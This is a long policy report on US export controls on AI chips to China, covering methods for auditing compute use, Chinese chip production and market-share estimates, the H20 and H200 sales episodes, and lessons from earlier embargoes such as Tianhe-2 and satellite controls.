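An audit of KYC checks tests whether the seller carried them out. The auditor reads the customer files, and BIS's computers compare them with licences and shipping records. It should be easy to notice if a seller filed no report on a company that bought 2,000 chips. When there is a report, the auditor can confirm that the seller asked the right questions, but may be no better than the seller at spotting a false answer.

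### Comparing declared use with a customer's business

The simplest check on how chips are used is for an auditor to compare the customer's stated business and computing plans with company registers, annual reports and accounts. The auditor would question a small biology laboratory that wanted thousands of chips, for example. This check is cheap and protects trade secrets because the auditor needs no access to the customer's computers.

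Avellar and Grunewald rate it low because a determined buyer can use a front company whose apparent business justifies the purchase. They would also limit the check to customers who use more than a set amount of computing, to spare everyone else the paperwork. But they acknowledge that some of the gravest uses, such as developing weapons of mass destruction, may not need exceptionally large amounts of computing. The small military models that take minutes or hours to train would also fall below almost any practical cut-off.

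### Auditing how much a customer computes

A cloud provider already records which chips each customer used and for how long, for billing. In a compute audit, the provider applies the hardware formula for training compute to these records and utilisation data, then reports each customer's total twice a year. The auditor checks that the customers' chip-hours add up to the hours billed. The auditor can also compare the reports with the provider's electricity use, since busy chips draw far more power than idle ones.

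Such an audit can reach firm conclusions even from incomplete data. The Shenzhen customer that wanted 500 H100s for 90 days would be billed for 1.08 million chip-hours. Running at full speed throughout, the chips could perform 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 7.7 × 10²⁴ with faster 8-bit arithmetic. The auditor can therefore rule out a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on those chips without knowing their utilisation or seeing the customer's code.

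The same logs show how many chips a customer had at once, which is what matters under BIS's November 2026 limit of 12 million TPP. Avellar and Grunewald wrote before that rule came out and treated limits on cloud customers as a future possibility. The rule gives suppliers a strong reason to ask for such audits.

The audit covers only the provider's own business. A customer can divide its work among several providers, and Avellar and Grunewald think the providers would need to share information, much as banks do to detect fraud. A company or army that uses its own chips has no bills to audit. The total also includes everything the customer ran, so a large total doesn't prove that there was one large training run.

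### Telling training from other work

A provider can look at how chips behave to find out whether they are training a model. A large training run typically keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, constantly exchanging results. Inference for the public tends to rise and fall with demand, and each server can do more of its work alone. Software can learn to recognise these patterns from power use, network traffic, memory traffic and the activity of the chips' cores, without reading the customer's data.

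*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. They were trained on datasets such as MIT's Supercloud, a collection of records from a university computing cluster. The users weren't trying to hide anything, however, and no one has systematically tested the classifiers against deliberate evasion. Accuracy also falls when a customer spreads training across several providers.

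Even a classifier that is 95% accurate can produce many false alarms. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 jobs, 50 of which are AI training, and the classifier misclassifies 5% of each kind. It flags about 48 of the training jobs and about 48 of the other 950, so half of its alarms are wrong. A reporting system would need someone to follow up each alarm, or a second source of evidence.

On a cloud that serves mostly AI companies, the harder task is separating training from inference. Reinforcement learning mixes the two, and a classifier might label the compute used to generate practice answers as inference, although the European Commission would count it towards the training total.

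Power readings alone are a cruder way to tell what chips are computing. Training the BLOOM language model used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, but a climate simulation can draw as much power for as long. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, no published study measures how often power-based detection misidentifies other work as AI training.

### Records signed by the chip

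A chip that counted its own operations and signed the total would remove the need to trust the provider's logs. The cheapest design would use the counters that the H100 already has for operations, memory traffic and power. Engineers built these counters to find faults, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes them as the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat.

A sturdier design adds thousands of security circuits, each of which reduces a usage allowance as the chip works. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use less than 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Another design puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor everything that enters and leaves the AI chip, though nobody has published how much this would slow the chip down.

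The same paper cites estimates that the feature would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. The millions of chips already installed would still lack the feature.

A count of operations also doesn't show which model they produced. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in 2023 in which each chip occasionally stores a short fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The developer keeps a record of its data, code and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector collects fingerprints from a random sample of chips, asks the developer which training run each came from, and repeats short stretches of that run to check that they give the same result. If every fingerprint matches a declared run, large undeclared runs on those chips are unlikely.

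Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposed international agreements, four of which include some form of cryptographic proof of training. The inspector must be able to rerun the developer's work without stealing it, which requires a computer that both sides trust. Even an honest rerun may not match exactly, because chips can round numbers slightly differently. Nvidia's signed check confirms how a chip is configured but not what it computed, so it can't provide this proof.

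### Why size is easier to audit than purpose

Several companies have records that indicate the size of a training run. The chipmaker knows how many chips it sold, the data centre knows how long they ran, and the power company knows roughly how heavily they were used. To hide a large run, a developer would have to make all these records consistent with a smaller one. An auditor who has to guess the chips' utilisation may be wrong by a factor of two, but that is usually accurate enough to tell a run of 10²⁴ FLOP from one of 10²⁶.

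An inspector can't tell what a model is for from its chip use or power consumption. A model that counts cars in satellite images and one that counts tanks can use the same chips for the same number of hours, with the same power curve. An inspector who could read the training data would learn much more, because thousands of labelled images of missile launchers would suggest a military purpose. Few companies would allow that, and it would help only with specialised models, since a general language model learns from much the same text whether the customer is a bank or an army.

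Officials could therefore be reasonably confident of enforcing a limit on how much computing a Chinese company rents, at least where the provider cooperates. They could not be reasonably confident of enforcing a promise that the resulting model will stay out of military hands. The same would be true of any agreement with China that relied on these methods.

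## Chinese chip production and purchasing since 2022

Chinese suppliers' share of China's AI chip market rose from less than a fifth in 2023, the year after the United States first restricted AI chip exports, to almost two-thirds in the first half of 2026. The controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips, and critics blame the controls for the shift and expect more American sales to slow it. But when the United States reopened sales in 2025 and 2026, the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying American chips. Chinese factories still can't produce enough chips to supply the computing power those companies want, and fall far short of it, largely because the United States and its allies also restrict chipmaking tools and memory.

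### Who supplies China's AI chips

Bernstein, an investment research firm, put Chinese suppliers' share for 2023 at 17% in one report, cited in Liberal.gr's *Κίνα*, and at 19% in another, cited by AIgazine. Figures for 2025 and 2026 come from IDC, a market research company that counts chips shipped. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* and TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) summarise IDC's reports. 世界新聞網's *瑞銀：中國AI晶片境內市占率 2028年料達88%* gives the combined Chinese share for early 2026.

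| Period | All Chinese suppliers | Huawei | Nvidia | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 17–19% | no figure | no figure | Bernstein |
| 2024 | no figure | 23% | 66% | Bernstein |
| 2025 | 41% (1.65 million chips) | 20% (812,000) | 55% (2.2 million) | IDC |
| First half of 2026 | 64% (about 1.3 million) | 28% (572,000) | 34% (678,000) | IDC |

Bernstein and IDC count differently, so Huawei's apparent dip in 2025 probably wasn't a real decline. Bernstein estimated Nvidia's share that year at 40%, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, while IDC estimated it at 55%.

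IDC's figures show Chinese chips replacing Nvidia's in a market that hardly grew. Suppliers shipped about 2 million chips in the first half of 2026, the same rate as in 2025, but Chinese suppliers' monthly shipments were about 55% above their 2025 average and Nvidia's were 38% below. These figures exclude the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh) reports that IFP expects those chips to make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026.

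Nvidia's 678,000 chips are hard to explain, because the company officially shipped no new AI chips to Chinese customers in those six months, according to Tom's Hardware, and Jensen Huang said in May that its share of the Chinese market was zero. IDC didn't say which products it had counted, or whether they included the B200 and B300, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell in China (凤凰网, *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%*, 2026). Smuggling could account for some of the 678,000. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) claims that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At about one kilowatt per H100, that would be 1.5 million H100s, or fewer of the newer chips, which use more power.

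Whether Nvidia or Huawei supplied more computing power also depends on the product mix. If all 678,000 Nvidia chips were H20s, they had the arithmetic speed of about 100,000 H100s, less than a third of what Huawei probably supplied. If they were all H200s, Nvidia supplied about twice as much as Huawei. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, claimed in the autumn that the company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. IDC's unit count for the first half of the year doesn't support his claim, though he may have used a different measure or a later period.

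### How many chips Huawei makes

In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make only 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made 800,000, close to IDC's count of 812,000 shipped.

Kessler's estimate was too low by a factor of four, but China's factories don't account for all of the difference. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, showed processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had obtained about $500 million of TSMC's wafers through an intermediary in 2024, despite the controls. Chinese firms also stockpiled about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in the months before the United States restricted it.

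Epoch AI converts output into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak arithmetic speed. Its median estimates are:

| Year | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 800,000 chips | 4.5 million chips |
| 2026 | 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents | 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100-equivalents |
| 2028, if Huawei uses only Chinese memory | about 1 million H100-equivalents | nearly 100 million H100-equivalents |
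| 2030, on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory | 12–18 million H100-equivalents | no estimate |

Huawei's output in 2026 is thus under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the upper end of the uncertainty range. Feith (2026), testifying to the Senate Banking Committee, cited a lower IFP estimate of 1% to 2%, but IFP compared Huawei with all American chip companies.

Estimates for Chinese suppliers as a whole vary more. JPMorgan expects them to supply about 2 million chips in 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *美收緊晶片出口管制 摩根大通估2028年陸產AI晶片自供率達8成*. IDC's first-half figure implies 2.6 million for the full year if the pace holds. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a TrendForce forecast of 5 million "high-end" chips. Some headline figures also count dies instead of finished chips. MEXC's *Huawei's aggressive AI chip target threatens Nvidia's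 market dominance* cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, but Huawei's leading chip at the time contained two dies.

### How the chips compare

Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor but different memory. Epoch AI's figures allow a comparison with Nvidia's chips by TPP, the measure of speed in the US rules:

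| Chip | Year | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 15,840 | 3.4 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2024 | 2,368 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 15,840 | 4.8 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2025 | about 12,500 | 3.2 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 54,000 | 8.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | early 2026 | 8,000 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 8,000 | 4.0 |

Huawei's Ascend 950 has half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, which came out four years earlier. It is also slower than Huawei's own 910C on this measure, probably because Huawei can no longer rely on TSMC's dies and has had to design smaller ones. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950, and Epoch AI expects the gap between the two companies' best chips to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. Huawei may narrow the gap slightly sooner than Epoch AI assumed. In September, Huawei said its next chip, the 960, would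 be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*.

Chinese chips are more useful for inference than their arithmetic speed suggests. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300, the two chips provide the same memory bandwidth per dollar. The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing's tech push* reports that Morgan Stanley analysts believe Chinese chipmakers are winning orders because their chips can generate text at a competitive price. Huawei also compensates for weak chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's equivalent, but uses more power.

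Training is harder, partly because most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is years behind. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. It then adapted its V4 model to run on Ascend chips and gave Huawei, but not Nvidia, early access to it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. According to Singh, DeepSeek plans to train V5 mainly on the Ascend 950 in 2027, while other large Chinese companies still depend on CUDA for training. If DeepSeek succeeds, that will be much stronger evidence than any market share that Huawei's chips can replace Nvidia's.

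### Factories and yields

SMIC makes the Ascend 950 without extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which China cannot buy. SMIC's process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its next generation of chips. Epoch AI expects the ratio to stay at about two to one until 2030.

SMIC also loses more chips to defects. If defects fall randomly on a wafer, the share of dies without one, known as the yield, is roughly:

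Y = e^(−D × A)

D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the die's area. SMIC doesn't publish its yields, but Epoch AI assumes for illustration that 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone processors work. At the same defect density, the yield would be about 35% for a 400-square-millimetre die like those in the Ascend 950, 18% for the 910C's 665-square-millimetre dies, and 12% for an 800-square-millimetre die, which is close to the size of an H100. Because more of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, Huawei would get more than three times as many working dies per wafer with the Ascend 950's design as with the 910C's.

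According to index.vn, Morgan Stanley estimates that China made about 8,000 wafers a month in 2023 on processes of 12 nanometres or below, and will make 42,000 by 2028 and 50,000 by 2030, with yields improving to around 50%. VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc sẽ tự chủ 76% chip GPU AI* dates the 8,000 figure to last year instead. Tom's Hardware describes a Chinese goal of 100,000 wafers a month at 7 and 5 nanometres within about two years, and half a million by 2030. The 2030 goal is ten times Morgan Stanley's forecast for that year, so it is better evidence of China's ambitions than of its future output.

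### Memory

High-bandwidth memory is an even tighter limit. Epoch AI expects 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, half of them with ordinary, slower memory. It expects only 240,000 of the other 750,000 to use high-bandwidth memory made in China. The rest depend on the old stockpile, which is due to run out this year, and on smuggling, which Epoch AI calls a highly speculative part of its estimate.

CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, is expanding quickly. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects it to start 30,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI uses these figures to separate two causes of Huawei's disadvantage. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, the gap in computing power would be:

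- in 2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200
- in 2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

The first number in each line is how many times more usable memory Nvidia has, and the second is how much more computing power it gets from each gigabyte. China's memory shortage eases greatly over two years, but the gap in total output only halves because Nvidia's chips are improving faster.

If the United States relaxed the memory controls, Huawei could immediately make more Ascend chips. But even if Huawei obtained ten times as much memory through smuggling as China could supply it in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

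Huawei also plans to get around the tool controls by stacking processor dies vertically, using bonding machines that US rules mostly don't cover. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of such machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. But Huawei doesn't expect to use the technique in an Ascend chip until 2030.

### The forecast of 90% by 2028

A widely repeated forecast has local suppliers meeting up to 90% of Chinese demand for AI chips by 2028. It doesn't exactly match any of the main published estimates, and it probably rounds one of them or combines two:

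| Forecaster | Forecast for Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|
| TrendForce | nearly 90% of the market for high-end AI chips in 2026 |
| UBS | 83% of the market in 2027 and 88% in 2028 |
| Bernstein | 93% of sales in 2028 |
| JPMorgan | about 80% of demand from AI infrastructure in 2028 |
| Morgan Stanley | 76% of AI processors in 2030 |

UBS's forecast, published on 24 November 2026, is the closest match in both number and year. TrendForce's figure is closest to 90%, but it is for 2026. As recently as December 2025, TrendForce expected about 50% for 2026.

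IDC's figures make TrendForce's forecast look too high. Chinese suppliers had a 64% share in the first half of the year, so they could average 90% for the full year only if the market were 2.6 times as large in the second half and they supplied every chip sold in those six months. TrendForce may be leaving out smuggled chips or older models, in which case the two companies are measuring different markets.

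Chinese suppliers can also have a high market share during a shortage. TrendForce expects their shipments to grow by 83% while their share doubles from 45% to 90%, which would mean that the whole market shrinks by about 8%. Tom's Hardware also warns that the market could contract sharply without American chips. Bernstein expects supply to catch up with demand in 2028, but its forecast assumes that Chinese output rises from $39 billion in 2027 to $91 billion a year later, slightly more than the $88 billion of expected demand. SMIC and CXMT would have to meet very ambitious targets to achieve that increase.

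Chinese suppliers will probably account for 80% to 90% of chip purchases inside China by 2028, since Beijing can raise that share directly by keeping foreign chips out. Even if these forecasts are correct, Chinese companies may still have less computing power than they want.

### The H20 ban and China's response

The United States stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and agreed to allow them again in July. Bernstein estimated that month that the ban would cost Nvidia $16.8 billion in sales. Chinese suppliers had gained only about $1.5 billion in extra sales during the ban. The two figures cover different periods, but the difference suggests Chinese factories couldn't replace the H20 quickly, even with eager buyers. ByteDance and Tencent alone had ordered 800,000 of Nvidia's chips before the ban.

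Bernstein expected Nvidia to recover $10.5 billion of the lost sales by the end of the year. But on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20. The agency noted that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions, which the Chip Security Act had proposed in May. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches.

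*China aims to triple AI chip output* (Tomás, 2025) reports that in August officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others to pause H20 purchases during a national-security review. They particularly discouraged using the chip for government and security work. They had also told state-owned computing hubs to get more than half of their chips from Chinese manufacturers. The Financial Times reported that Chinese leaders were offended by Howard Lutnick's statement that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

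Companies still wanted the H20. Peddie's *Chinese AI GPU needs and ambitions* describes strong demand for Nvidia's products despite the warnings. It also describes city targets for Chinese chips to supply 70% of local needs by 2027. But Nvidia did not regain the H20 sales that Bernstein had expected.

The security complaint may have been sincere, a pretext for industrial policy, or both. Chinese officials had reason to fear a chip that an American company could locate or disable, since members of Congress were openly asking for one. They were also promoting local chips for other reasons, and the complaint suited that goal. Whatever the motive, tracking features can make a chip harder to sell in China, even if they make it easier to export from the United States. A policy that offers China more chips in exchange for monitoring has to overcome this resistance, which would be harder if the monitoring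 were built into the hardware.

### Weak sales of the H200

The H200 was a better test of demand because it is a much better chip. It has about twice the Ascend 950's arithmetic speed and 20% more memory bandwidth than the 950DT, so poor performance can't explain why Chinese companies bought so few.

By May 2026, disputes over customs and American demands to monitor the chips' use had blocked deliveries, according to Finance.ua's *Huawei готовится к доминированию на рынке ИИ-чипов Китая в 2026 году*, while Chinese officials were recommending domestic alternatives. In July, Kessler told Congress that there had been "very few shipments" compared with the licences BIS had granted. He also said that BIS had refused some orders, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026). The US government is therefore partly responsible for the low sales.

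*China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms* (Liu, 2026) reported in July that Beijing had also increased pressure to buy Chinese chips, directly pressing large AI companies to use more of them. *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026) describes a planned national data center network that would get 80% of its chips from Chinese suppliers, though limited production could delay it beyond 2028. Chinese technology executives surveyed by Bloomberg Intelligence in June said they spent 30% of their AI chip budgets on local products and expected to spend 46% over the next 12 months.

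Sales picked up in the autumn, and Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from licensed products in one quarter before it stopped shipping. If an H200 costs about $30,000, that would pay for around 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of what Chinese customers buy in a quarter.

On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had placed few orders for the H200, and linked this to its efforts to develop its own chips. In the same interview, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said China was "probably many years behind". Epoch AI's estimate of a three-to-four-year lag broadly supports this. His account of the orders is less certain, because Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China. If that is right, Chinese companies had ordered many chips, and their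 own government was keeping them out.

The H20 and H200 episodes show that American permission no longer determines how many American chips China buys, because the Chinese government has refused chips that Chinese companies wanted. The United States therefore can't count on slowing China's switch to domestic chips just by approving more sales.

These episodes don't show how China would have responded to reliable access to Nvidia's best chips. The US government offered older or weakened products, attached conditions and had already reversed its policy once. A Chinese company that built its data centres around the H20 in early 2025 would have lost its supplier within months. The Chinese government's preference for local chips may therefore be partly a reaction to years of controls, and relaxing the controls late wouldn't necessarily undo it.

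### What China was doing before October 2022

China was trying to make its own chips long before the AI chip controls. In 2014 the government published a national plan for the industry and set up an investment fund, usually called the Big Fund, with about 139 billion yuan. It added a second fund of about 204 billion yuan in 2019. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, set a target of producing 70% of core components and materials at home by 2025.

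Several of today's Chinese suppliers were active before the first AI chip rule in October 2022. CXMT was founded in 2016. Huawei launched the first Ascend 910 in 2019, and by then Alibaba and Baidu had also announced AI chips. In July 2022, the analysis firm TechInsights reported that SMIC was already making a 7-nanometre chip.

China would almost certainly have subsidised an AI chip industry even without the October 2022 rule. The United States gave Beijing new reasons to finance chipmaking when it cut off ZTE in 2018 and put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, but China's plans of 2014 and 2015 came before both decisions.

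The larger change after 2022 was in what companies bought. Before the controls, a Chinese internet company had little reason to choose a slower domestic chip with worse software, regardless of the government's targets. The controls blocked sales of some Nvidia chips and made the supply of others uncertain. *China's AI chip industry will grow but still lag* (2024) predicted that Chinese firms would buy more domestic chips because they feared tighter restrictions. Restrictions did tighten a year later, with the H20 ban.

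State support also grew. A third Big Fund, set up in 2024 with 344 billion yuan, is about as large as the first two combined. Besides subsidising suppliers, the government began telling buyers what to purchase. Wendy Chang, an analyst at MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, called this "a giant bet that domestic technology could compete".

The effect of the controls can't be separated precisely from that of the generative AI boom, which began within weeks of the first rule. Demand for AI chips would have soared without the controls, and some Chinese companies would have bought local chips because Nvidia couldn't supply everyone. Most plausibly, Beijing had long wanted Chinese companies to replace foreign chips with local ones, and the controls made them more willing to do so and to pay for it.

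### Would more sales keep China on American technology?

Nvidia argues that developers who can't buy its chips will stop writing software for CUDA and help improve a competitor's platform instead. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, has repeatedly complained that the US government is forcing the company to hand a $50 billion Chinese market to Huawei. Sales in China would also help pay for Nvidia's research.

The software part of the argument has some support. Epoch AI describes a feedback loop in which developers push chips to their limits and expose faults, which the manufacturer then fixes. The controls send more of this work to Huawei. For example, DeepSeek worked with Huawei on V4, which led other Chinese companies to order Ascend chips sooner. Global Times reports in *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* that more than ten Chinese chipmakers had adapted their products to a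 SenseTime model by its release in November 2026, though it acknowledges that moving models between platforms remains costly.

Opponents reply that China would replace Nvidia anyway and would use American chips to stay competitive in the meantime. EconoTimes' *China Seeks to Push Out Nvidia but Still Needs U.S. AI Chips* (2026) reports that the conservative Heritage Foundation made this case in December 2026, arguing that Beijing eventually wants Nvidia out of the country but still needs its chips. Beijing's behaviour fits this argument. It discouraged purchases of the H20 and H200, yet its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures when the United States restricted rented chips in November, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports.

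Nvidia's argument may also have backfired by giving Beijing a reason to limit the company's sales. Phelix Lee, an analyst at Morningstar, thinks Huang's talk of keeping China on American technology alerted Beijing to the danger of depending on it.

Chinese developers have also been able to stay on CUDA without official sales, using Nvidia chips from rentals, older stock and smuggling. The November rule threatens one of the largest remaining sources, so its effects will show how much this access matters. Bank of America expects tighter restrictions to send more orders to Chinese manufacturers, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *华尔街金融机构：美国技术限制或加速中国半导体自主化进程*. JPMorgan also sees demand moving to local suppliers, but estimates that supplies of many AI hardware components already fall 25% to 30% short.

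With a shortage that large, new orders may raise prices before they raise output. Tom's Hardware reports that the price of the Ascend 950PR had already risen about 20% by May. Higher prices give SMIC and CXMT more money to build factories, but they can't buy the most advanced tools with it. Blocking Nvidia's chips therefore leaves China with less computing power in the short term, but gives Chinese chipmakers customers and revenue in the longer term. How quickly they can use that revenue depends mainly on the tool controls.

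Trump suggested in November that the United States might allow sales of Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once newer chips have overtaken Blackwell. Huawei expects its Ascend 970 to be ready in 2028, and Epoch AI thinks it could come close to Nvidia's B200, one of the first Blackwell products. By the time the United States allows those sales, Chinese companies may have a domestic chip of similar speed whose supply American officials cannot cut off.

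## What earlier embargoes and economic studies show

Past cases and economic studies show that an embargo can give the target country's manufacturers more customers while cutting them off from the tools and parts they need. It can take years to tell which effect is stronger. Huawei is now China's largest domestic supplier of AI chips, although *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) quotes earlier press reports that US sanctions had dealt it a "lethal blow" and left it "crippled".

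### A simple model of substitution

Suppose buyers in a country want M units of computing power a year and local manufacturers can make K. The manufacturers spend their revenue on new factories, so their output grows by a fraction a each year, while demand grows by a fraction g. If an embargo forces buyers to take everything the manufacturers can produce, local output will catch up with demand after T years:

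T = ln(M ÷ K) ÷ ln((1 + a) ÷ (1 + g))

The formula works only if a is larger than g, because otherwise local output never catches up. Without an embargo, buyers choose the better foreign product, and local manufacturers have little reason to expand unless their government pays them to.

In an example with invented numbers, buyers want 100 units and local manufacturers can make 20. Their output grows by 50% a year if they can buy any tools they like, but by only 10% if the embargo also covers tools.

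| Illustrative time to self-sufficiency | Tools available | Tools restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Demand stays the same | 4 years | 17 years |
| Demand grows by 20% a year | 7 years | never |

Even in the four-year case, buyers go without computing power equal to about 2.4 years of their demand before local output catches up. An embargo can therefore cause a substantial delay and still result in a rival industry.

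A rival is most likely to emerge if local companies already make a usable product, lack customers more than know-how, and can still buy tools. If they can already sell everything they make, an embargo is more likely to cause only a delay, especially when demand is growing quickly.

In this example, foreign sales would not harm local manufacturers if buyers took the 20 local units first and bought from foreign companies only the 80 that local factories can't make. Few buyers would choose to do that, but a government could make them. In that case, a lighter embargo would give the country more computing power without slowing its own industry.

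The model leaves out differences in quality and suppliers in third countries, both of which mattered in the cases below.

### Tianhe-2 and Sunway TaihuLight

In June 2013, Tianhe-2, built by China's National University of Defense Technology, became the fastest supercomputer on the TOP500 list. It ran on Intel processors and performed 33.9 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second (33.9 petaflops) on the list's test, which is to solve a very large set of equations. The university planned to use newer Intel chips to raise Tianhe-2's theoretical peak from 55 to about 100 petaflops.

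The Commerce Department told Intel in August 2014 that it needed a licence for such sales and then refused to grant one. In February 2015, BIS added the university and three national supercomputing centres to the Entity List, saying it believed Tianhe-2 and an earlier machine were used in work on nuclear explosives. The refusal became public that April.

In June 2016, another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place with 93 petaflops, using 40,960 Chinese SW26010 processors. The American refusal is unlikely to have led to this, though many people thought it had. TaihuLight appeared only 22 months after Intel learned that it needed a licence, and designing a new processor and building a machine of this size around it usually takes longer. A different organisation built TaihuLight, using a family of processors that China had been developing since the previous decade. In 2011, the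 Sunway BlueLight supercomputer had already run on about 8,700 earlier chips from that family.

Tianhe-2 itself is a better test of the refusal's effect. The refusal led the university to design its own chip, the Matrix-2000, to replace the missing Intel parts. It also substantially delayed the upgraded machine, which appeared on the TOP500 list in June 2018 with 61.4 petaflops, about three years later than planned. The university had experience designing processors, and because the state was paying for the machine, the university didn't need an embargo to guarantee a customer for its chip.

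The TOP500 ranking also made TaihuLight look more capable than it was, because the machine had little memory bandwidth for its arithmetic speed. On HPCG, a test that depends more on moving data, it reached 0.37 petaflops, while the older Tianhe-2 reached 0.58. Chinese processors did not take over the wider market either. Most of the other Chinese machines on the 2016 list used Intel chips, which ordinary Chinese buyers could still import.

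Chinese organisations that designed their own processors could still depend on outside manufacturers. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), lists seven more Chinese supercomputing organisations that the United States put on the Entity List in 2021, including Sunway Microelectronics and the processor designer Phytium. Phytium relied on TSMC to make its chips, and TSMC reportedly stopped taking its orders after the listing.

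### Satellites after 1999

American companies used to sell communications satellites to Chinese operators, and Chinese rockets launched satellites for American manufacturers. After some of these launches failed, the manufacturers Loral and Hughes helped investigate, and members of Congress feared that the companies' advice had improved Chinese missiles. Congress therefore moved commercial satellites to the US Munitions List, effective March 1999, which put them under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). These rules had no exemption for small amounts of American content, so a European satellite with a single controlled part could need US approval for export.

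The French company Alcatel, whose satellite business is now part of Thales Alenia Space, began designing "ITAR-free" satellites, meant to contain no controlled American parts. China launched several, including Chinasat 6B in 2007. Thales Alenia abandoned the product line in 2013, after it emerged that the satellites contained controlled parts that an American supplier, Aeroflex, had exported without the required licences.

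Industry groups blamed the 1999 rule change for a steep fall in the American share of the satellite market. One widely quoted count put that share at 73% in 1995 and 25% in 2005. Another put it at an average of 83% before the change and 50% afterwards. The two counts probably covered different sales or years, and neither shows how much of the fall the rules caused.

Other factors also affected the American share. In the late 1990s, American companies were building large satellite fleets for Iridium and Globalstar, which made the starting share unusually high. Both operators went bankrupt, and the collapse of the telecoms boom cut orders for other satellites. European companies had also been building communications satellites for decades with government support.

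China's own satellite industry also predates the 1999 rules. Its DFH-3 communications satellite had been in orbit since 1997. China could export a larger successor, the DFH-4, but the one it launched for Nigeria in 2007 failed after about 18 months. The rules may have encouraged this programme, but European satellites filled the gap sooner.

The United States moved most commercial communications satellites back to the Commerce Department's control list in 2014 but kept the ban on exports to China. The episode is good evidence that a unilateral control can shift sales to suppliers in allied countries, but weaker evidence that a control on AI chips would do so, since much of the non-American chip supply depends on US technology that the foreign direct product rules cover.

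### Chinese companies and the 2007 military rule

The study closest to this report's question is *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which tested how a use-based control affected Chinese manufacturers. BIS introduced the control in 2007 as an early version of what is now section 744.21. It required a licence for certain goods going to military end uses in China.

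BIS first proposed covering 77 categories of goods but dropped 18 after a review. The researchers compared companies that had imported goods still on the list with companies that had imported only the dropped ones. Their sample covered about 10,400 companies from 2000 to 2013. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the affected group.

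Affected companies became 18 percentage points less likely to import the controlled goods from the United States, and the value of those imports fell by 89.5%. They found some replacements elsewhere, but their worldwide imports of these goods still fell by 55.4%. Their research spending rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. The rise in patents lasted for at least six years and was concentrated in private companies.

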